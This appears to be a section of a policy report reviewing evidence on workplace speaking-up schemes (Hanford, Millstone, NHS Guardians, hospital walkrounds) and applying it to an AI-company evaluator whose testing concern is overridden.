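Much of the thinking about the second and third steps comes from Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School. She studies psychological safety, a team's belief that its members can admit an error, disagree or ask for help without being punished. In a study of hospital nursing units published in 1996, she expected better-led teams to make fewer mistakes with drugs, but their recorded error rates were higher. She concluded that nurses in these teams were more willing to discuss mistakes, so more mistakes were recorded.

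In 1999 Amy Edmondson published a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback and talking about errors, and teams that did more of this tended to perform better.

Both studies compared existing teams without changing how they worked, so neither proves that making a team feel safer will cause it to report more. A team might feel safe because its members have reported problems before and seen good results. *To Speak Up or Not to Speak Up*, a survey of health workers in a poorer region, acknowledges that its own data could reflect such reverse causality. To find out which comes first, someone has to change how an organisation treats concerns and observe what happens.

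### The Hanford Concerns Council

Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for American nuclear weapons and is now a clean-up site where contractors work for the Department of Energy. The Hanford Concerns Council brings contractors, worker advocates and neutral members together to resolve individual employees' concerns. A contractor on such a council has to persuade people who don't work for it, and an employee has allies among the members.

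The site's ordinary employee concerns programme works differently. A leaflet from the Hanford Employee Concerns Program (2025) describes the programme as a neutral third party that listens, gathers information and seeks a resolution. The programme may investigate a concern or pass it to another office. The Department of Energy's *Hanford Site-Wide Employee Concerns Program Procedure* (2024) records that a committee from the department and its contractors wrote the first version in 2013. It does not list worker advocates, who have seats on the council, as members of that committee.

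Settling individual cases well does not necessarily improve the rest of a site. *Employee Concerns Potential Advice Points*, a document about Hanford, reports that a federal nuclear safety board and the Department of Energy's own health and safety office both criticised how the department and its contractors handled employee concerns. It warns that employees who have no trustworthy way to raise concerns internally will stay silent or take them outside. The criticisms are about the ordinary programmes, so they don't count against the council's own work, but they give no sign that its approach had spread across the site.

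Judging the council's effect on culture would require knowing whether workers who had never used it became quicker to raise concerns. Even good results in the council's own cases could not show this.

An AI company could copy the council's mix of members by sending the evaluator's concern to a company engineer, someone from a whistleblower support group and an independent expert on model testing. The outsiders would need access to an unreleased model and the test plan, which companies guard closely, and the group would have to meet within days.

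### Millstone's restart

The Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut had to change how it treated employee concerns before it could operate again. In June 1996 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put Millstone's three reactors in a category of plants that must stay shut until their owner demonstrates substantial improvement and the commission authorises a restart (NRC, 1998). That October an independent NRC team blamed the plant's continuing trouble with employee concerns mainly on its work environment and management failures (NRC, 1996).

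On the same day, the NRC issued its *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996). According to the NRC's summary, the operator had to submit a plan before restarting any reactor for dealing with employees' safety concerns and ensuring that employees could raise them without fear of retaliation. It also had to hire an independent third party to oversee the plan.

The overseers had to be people who had never worked directly on Millstone. The NRC required them to audit how the company investigated concerns and complaints of discrimination, monitor the corrective work and survey employees. They had to send their findings to the company and the NRC at the same time, so managers could not withhold an unfavourable report from the NRC.

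The operator proposed Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC approved the firm. According to an NRC briefing, the firm, the company and NRC staff held about a dozen public meetings near the plant between May 1997 and January 1999 to discuss progress. The company's managers therefore had to defend their record in front of an outside reviewer, the regulator and local residents.

In May 1998, according to NRC (1999) staff, the commission agreed that the company had improved enough to support restarting Unit 3, on condition that Little Harbor continued its oversight. The commission lifted the order early the next year. One commissioner said in a published vote (NRC, 1999) that the company had kept up an effective programme for seven months with little involvement from Little Harbor. The commissioner still wanted Little Harbor to stay on as a consultant, citing a recent inspector general's report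 and the demanding work ahead at the site.

Unit 2 returned to power in May 1999, according to NEAC, a Connecticut council that monitored the recovery. At a later public meeting, NRC staff reported that they had just finished their third inspection since the previous July of how the plant handled concerns, and Little Harbor presented its own audit.

Older disputes took longer to settle. In March 1999 an independent review team was still analysing discrimination allegations from three investigations, according to NRC's *Millstone Units 1, 2, and 3* (1999). More than two decades later, an executive at Dominion, the plant's present owner, said that Millstone still had an employee concerns programme, "as every nuclear plant has", according to The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021). He also described the plant as a place where employees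 don't fear coming forward, but that is the owner's own assessment.

Millstone is stronger evidence than Hanford because outsiders repeatedly checked the company's performance over several years, but it is still only one plant. The oversight of concerns was also not the only change there. The NRC had ordered an independent check of the plant's design and repairs, and the site had a new management structure by 1999. The company also had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, since it could not run its reactors until the NRC was satisfied. The evaluator's company has no similar incentive, because SB 53 lets a developer release a model while it investigates a concern.

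### The Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

England's National Health Service (NHS) has run by far the largest test of a role dedicated to speaking up. The test followed a scandal at Stafford Hospital, where many employees had known about poor care for some time, according to *Openness in the NHS*. The lawyer Sir Robert Francis led an inquiry into the hospital and then a wider review. He found that staff kept quiet because they feared repercussions and felt that speaking up was futile, according to *Senior stakeholder views on policies to foster a culture of openness*.

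From October 2016, every NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals or other health services) had to have a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian. Guardians listen to staff in confidence, help them get a timely response and work with managers to remove barriers to speaking up. Their job resembles that of an organisational ombudsperson, but they record their cases and report the numbers, and many hold another post in the same trust. A separate National Guardian's Office trained and supported them.

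The National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026) gives the number of cases that staff brought to Guardians:

| Financial year | Cases |
|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 |
| 2018/19 | 12,244 |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 |
| 2020/21 | 20,388 |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 |
| First half of 2025/26 | 18,113 |

Cases increased more than fivefold in seven years, which the office took as a sign of growing confidence. But the number of Guardians also grew, from about 200 in 2017 to 1,519 by March 2026, as hospices, family doctors and private providers appointed them. Some of the extra cases must have come from places that had no Guardian before.

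In the first half of 2025/26, 17 per cent of cases involved patient safety or the quality of care, while 42 per cent involved inappropriate attitudes and behaviour. About 12 per cent were anonymous. In 2.6 per cent, the person indicated that they had suffered for speaking up. Among the 5,304 people who gave feedback, 74 per cent said they would speak up again. But there were more than three cases for every response, and people who gave up in frustration may have been less likely to reply.

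The annual NHS staff survey is a better guide to culture because it includes people who never went to a Guardian. Its score for speaking up fell from 6.45 out of 10 in 2024 to 6.37 in 2025, the lowest in five years. About 71 per cent of staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55 per cent were confident that their organisation would address them. Of the two barriers Francis identified, the belief that speaking up is futile now seems to be the larger.

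### What the evaluation of the Guardians found

*Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'* (Jones, Maben and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 87 Guardians, followed by three months at each of six trusts. The government had let trust boards decide how to set up the role. Only 11 of the 87 did it full-time, and 44 had a day a week or less. Most also held another job in the trust, sometimes in human resources, the department that many complaints are about.

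Senior managers told one new Guardian to expect one or two concerns a year, but the actual number was much higher. Guardians who were short of time dealt with urgent cases and put off looking for patterns or working on the trust's culture. Many found the job stressful. In the trusts where the role worked best, leaders went looking for problems and compared what Guardians heard with other information about the hospital.

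Jones and colleagues concluded that "Guardian" was a name for many different jobs, so comparing one trust's Guardian with another's was almost meaningless. They acknowledged that the people who agreed to be interviewed may have been more favourable to the scheme than those who did not. Their study is good evidence about why the role succeeded or struggled in particular trusts, but they could not use it to estimate how much Guardians changed the culture.

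National trends can't show whether Guardians changed safety culture either, because every trust had to appoint one, leaving none for comparison. The survey score fell by 0.08 between 2024 and 2025. Without Guardians, heavier workloads might have cut it by 0.20, in which case the Guardians prevented more than half of the fall. The Guardians may instead have made no difference, or lowered the score by raising expectations that trusts didn't meet. If the government had introduced Guardians in a random half of trusts two years before the rest, researchers could have begun to distinguish between these possibilities.

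### Why the national office closed

In July 2025 Dr Penny Dash's government-commissioned review of patient safety recommended that trusts and NHS England take over the work of the National Guardian's Office. The office closed on 30 June 2026 under the timetable in NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*, which gave the reason as combining the office's work with other ways of hearing from staff. The closure was therefore not a finding that Guardians had failed, and they remain a contractual requirement.

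NHS England now supports the Guardians' networks and provides their basic training. The office's in-depth reviews of particular groups and organisations have stopped. Many of the people NHS England consulted felt that those reviews had not achieved their purpose, but wanted some national learning to continue. Some feared that Guardians would be reluctant to seek advice from a body that also regulates their employers.

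The change also makes the figures harder to compare with earlier years. In 2026/27, NHS England is collecting data only from trusts and regional health boards, and these organisations submit the data instead of the Guardians. Next year's total could fall just because private providers and family doctors are no longer counted.

### Trials of leadership walkrounds

Hospitals have also tested leadership walkrounds, which are closer to collaborative review. An executive visits a ward, asks staff what might harm the next patient and promises to act on the answers. Senior managers and front-line staff look for hazards together without assigning blame. Unlike a review of the evaluator's concern, a walkround does not require anyone to file a complaint first, and it covers the whole ward.

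In *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes* (2005), Thomas, Sexton and colleagues report the first randomised trial of executive walkrounds, which they ran at a 711-bed teaching hospital in Houston. They divided the hospital into 23 units and randomly chose 11 for walkrounds. An executive visited each chosen unit three times, about four weeks apart, for 30 to 60 minutes each time. The executives promised to keep comments confidential and not to hold anyone responsible for revealing an error. By the time of the final survey, the hospital had addressed eight of the 12 problems that staff raised.

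Thomas and colleagues measured safety climate, meaning what staff think about safety where they work, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Nurses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Units with walkrounds** | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| **Units without walkrounds** | 79.0 | 77.9 |

The gap of 0.4 points afterwards could easily have arisen by chance. The researchers had hoped that nurses who attended would influence those who did not, and asked them to tell two colleagues about the session. They found no clear sign that the attendees' experience changed their colleagues' expectations.

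Nurses who had attended a walkround did score higher, at 81.0, against 74.9 for nurses in the other units who had not. Thomas and colleagues concluded that walkrounds improve the attitudes of those who take part. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the nurses were not randomly assigned to attend and the sessions took place only during the day. It also leaves out nurses in the other units who had attended a session elsewhere or weren't sure whether they had. With them included, those units averaged 77.9, which would cut the six-point gap in half.

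The trial might also have missed a small effect. About a third of the nurses who answered the final survey in the walkround units said they had attended a walkround. If attending raised a nurse's score by six points and affected nobody else, the average for these units would rise by only two points, which is hard to detect with 23 units.

A much larger trial had a more discouraging result. *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (Tucker and Singer, 2013) studied an 18-month programme in which senior managers observed front-line work and helped solve problems, and found that on average it made performance worse. The trial compared nurses' views of whether things had improved in 56 work areas at about 20 hospitals with those in 138 work areas at 48 other hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *"Management By Walking Around" may hurt outcomes*.

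The average concealed differences between work areas. Those that tackled easy problems first did better, probably because staff saw more action, while those that concentrated on the most valuable problems did not. Results were also better where a senior manager was responsible for making sure each problem got fixed. In *‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals may do more harm*, a statement from the Harvard School of Public Health, the researchers advised hospitals to act on problems they already knew about instead of collecting reports they could not handle. The trial did not randomly assign these approaches, so the explanation for the differences is less certain than the average result.

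This is a problem for the evaluator, whose concern is valuable but not easy to resolve. A company that followed the finding too literally would fix broken laptops and late test schedules and improve its survey scores, but it still would not run the third stage.

In an earlier study, seven hospitals tried to introduce walkrounds, but only two carried them out and monitored the results, according to AHRQ PSNet. Safety climate improved in both. The researchers concluded that walkrounds could be valuable but required considerable dedication. Hospitals that dedicated might have improved anyway, and nobody knows how the other five would have done with walkrounds.

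### Other attempts to encourage speaking up

Jones and colleagues also reviewed 34 studies, published between 2008 and 2018, of attempts to get health workers to speak up. The studies' methods and outcomes varied too much to combine the results into one average effect. Most attempts only partly worked. Most researchers tested staff in classrooms or simulations, and few checked whether staff spoke up more in real clinical work. Some had no measurements from before the training.

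Several kinds of team training led people to say they were more likely to speak up. But a workshop on conversational skills for anaesthetists made no significant difference compared with a control group, and the researchers thought the habit of staying quiet was too deep for education alone to change. A programme for medical students raised awareness of the rules for speaking up from 67 to 100 per cent, but the students still feared reprisals.

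The study that comes closest to testing the full chain involved ten hospitals that held workshops and forums to improve their culture. After two years, culture had improved significantly in six of them, and risk-adjusted death rates had fallen further in those six than in the other four. This is encouraging because the study measured patient outcomes as well as attitudes. But it compared hospitals where culture improved with hospitals where it didn't, so better management could have caused both the change in culture and the larger fall in deaths.

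Another study in the review looked at how hospitals investigate infections. At hospitals with better infection prevention, staff had more chances to speak up, and investigations were collaborative rather than interrogative. Supporters of collaborative review have this contrast in mind, but the evidence comes from interviews, and staff may find it easier to discuss infections calmly when there are few of them.

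### Does the culture come first?

A channel may work well only where the culture is already good. In one study from the review, 25 medical practices set up forums where staff could raise safety concerns, and only seven succeeded. Success depended on whether the lead doctor or practice manager encouraged discussion. Some of these leaders refused to let junior colleagues run any part of the meetings, and those colleagues eventually "gave up in the face of this tag team opposition".

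If this explanation is right, much of the evidence in favour of joint review is misleading. Companies whose managers welcome disagreement are more likely to adopt joint review, keep it and report good results. The same managers would probably have restarted the evaluator's test without it. Jones and colleagues found it ironic that speaking-up schemes often failed because of the hierarchies they were meant to weaken.

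The two explanations can both be true. At Millstone, the NRC blamed the work environment and management for the failure of the existing concerns programme, which fits the view that culture determines whether such a programme works. But the plant then improved under outside pressure, despite its poor culture. Perhaps a channel can change a poor culture only when somebody outside the company has power over its managers. One plant is not enough to establish that, but it would explain why voluntary schemes do so little at companies with poor cultures.

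### How joint review can wear down dissent

A review meant to produce agreement can do so by tiring out the person who disagrees. Suppose the evaluator meets daily with managers and engineers who think two stages of testing were enough. Nobody offers new evidence, but at each meeting there is a 20 per cent chance that she drops her objection. After five meetings, the chance that she is still objecting is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If she gives up, the company could record the concern as resolved by consensus, and a survey might count her as a satisfied user.

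An employee at Millstone, whose name the NRC removed from its published file, had a similar experience before the 1996 order. He told the company in writing that he was dissatisfied with its responses to his concerns, which included the handling of spent fuel, and that an independent review team might satisfy him. He later wrote that the task force investigating his concerns was not addressing them, and he took them to the company's concerns programme and the regulator, according to NRC records. A less determined employee might have stopped at the task force, leaving its managers with no sign that anything was wrong.

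Politeness, like pressure, can keep people from speaking up. Jones and colleagues warn that mutual respect, which psychological safety depends on, can turn into deference to senior colleagues. In one hospital that introduced team debriefings, staff became more confident about raising concerns but still avoided discussing the performance of individual colleagues. The evaluator's concern is partly about a decision her managers made, and a friendly meeting could skip that decision even though it is the main point.

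OpenAI's review of safety concerns can end with the researcher unconvinced. A company can reduce the risks of such a review by writing down the researcher's objection before the first meeting and recording what evidence, if any, changed her mind. It should also schedule the review to end before the release and tell her that she may go to a regulator at any point. If she still disagrees at the end, the company should note this in the record and send it to someone who did not make the original decision.

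### Where change did occur

Visible action is the most common feature of the successful cases. It distinguished the better work areas in Tucker and Singer's trial, and NHS staff complain most about its absence. In Relias Media's *Popularity of safety walks surges*, Singer warns that asking about problems and then doing nothing creates a "negative spiral around safety culture". Jones and colleagues likewise found that psychological safety suffered when executives promised to respond to staff and did not. A company that invites an evaluator to a review and then releases the model without acting on her concerns may damage its safety culture more than one that never invited her.

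Support from whoever controls the work, such as a hospital executive or the head of a small medical practice, is also a recurring factor, as is time. Guardians who had one day a week for the role rarely got as far as changing anyone's habits, and the order at Millstone stayed in place for more than two years. Several of the studies in Jones and colleagues' review that reported only positive results involved teams from different professions. In the evaluator's case, that would mean including engineers from outside her managers' team, who have less reason to defer to those managers.

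These conditions are reasonable guesses about what a company should try, but researchers mostly identified them after seeing which sites had done well, and no trial has randomly assigned them. Outside enforcement has even less evidence because it was present only at Millstone. However, Millstone is also the only case in which an organisation that had been ignoring its employees had to prove to somebody else that it had stopped.
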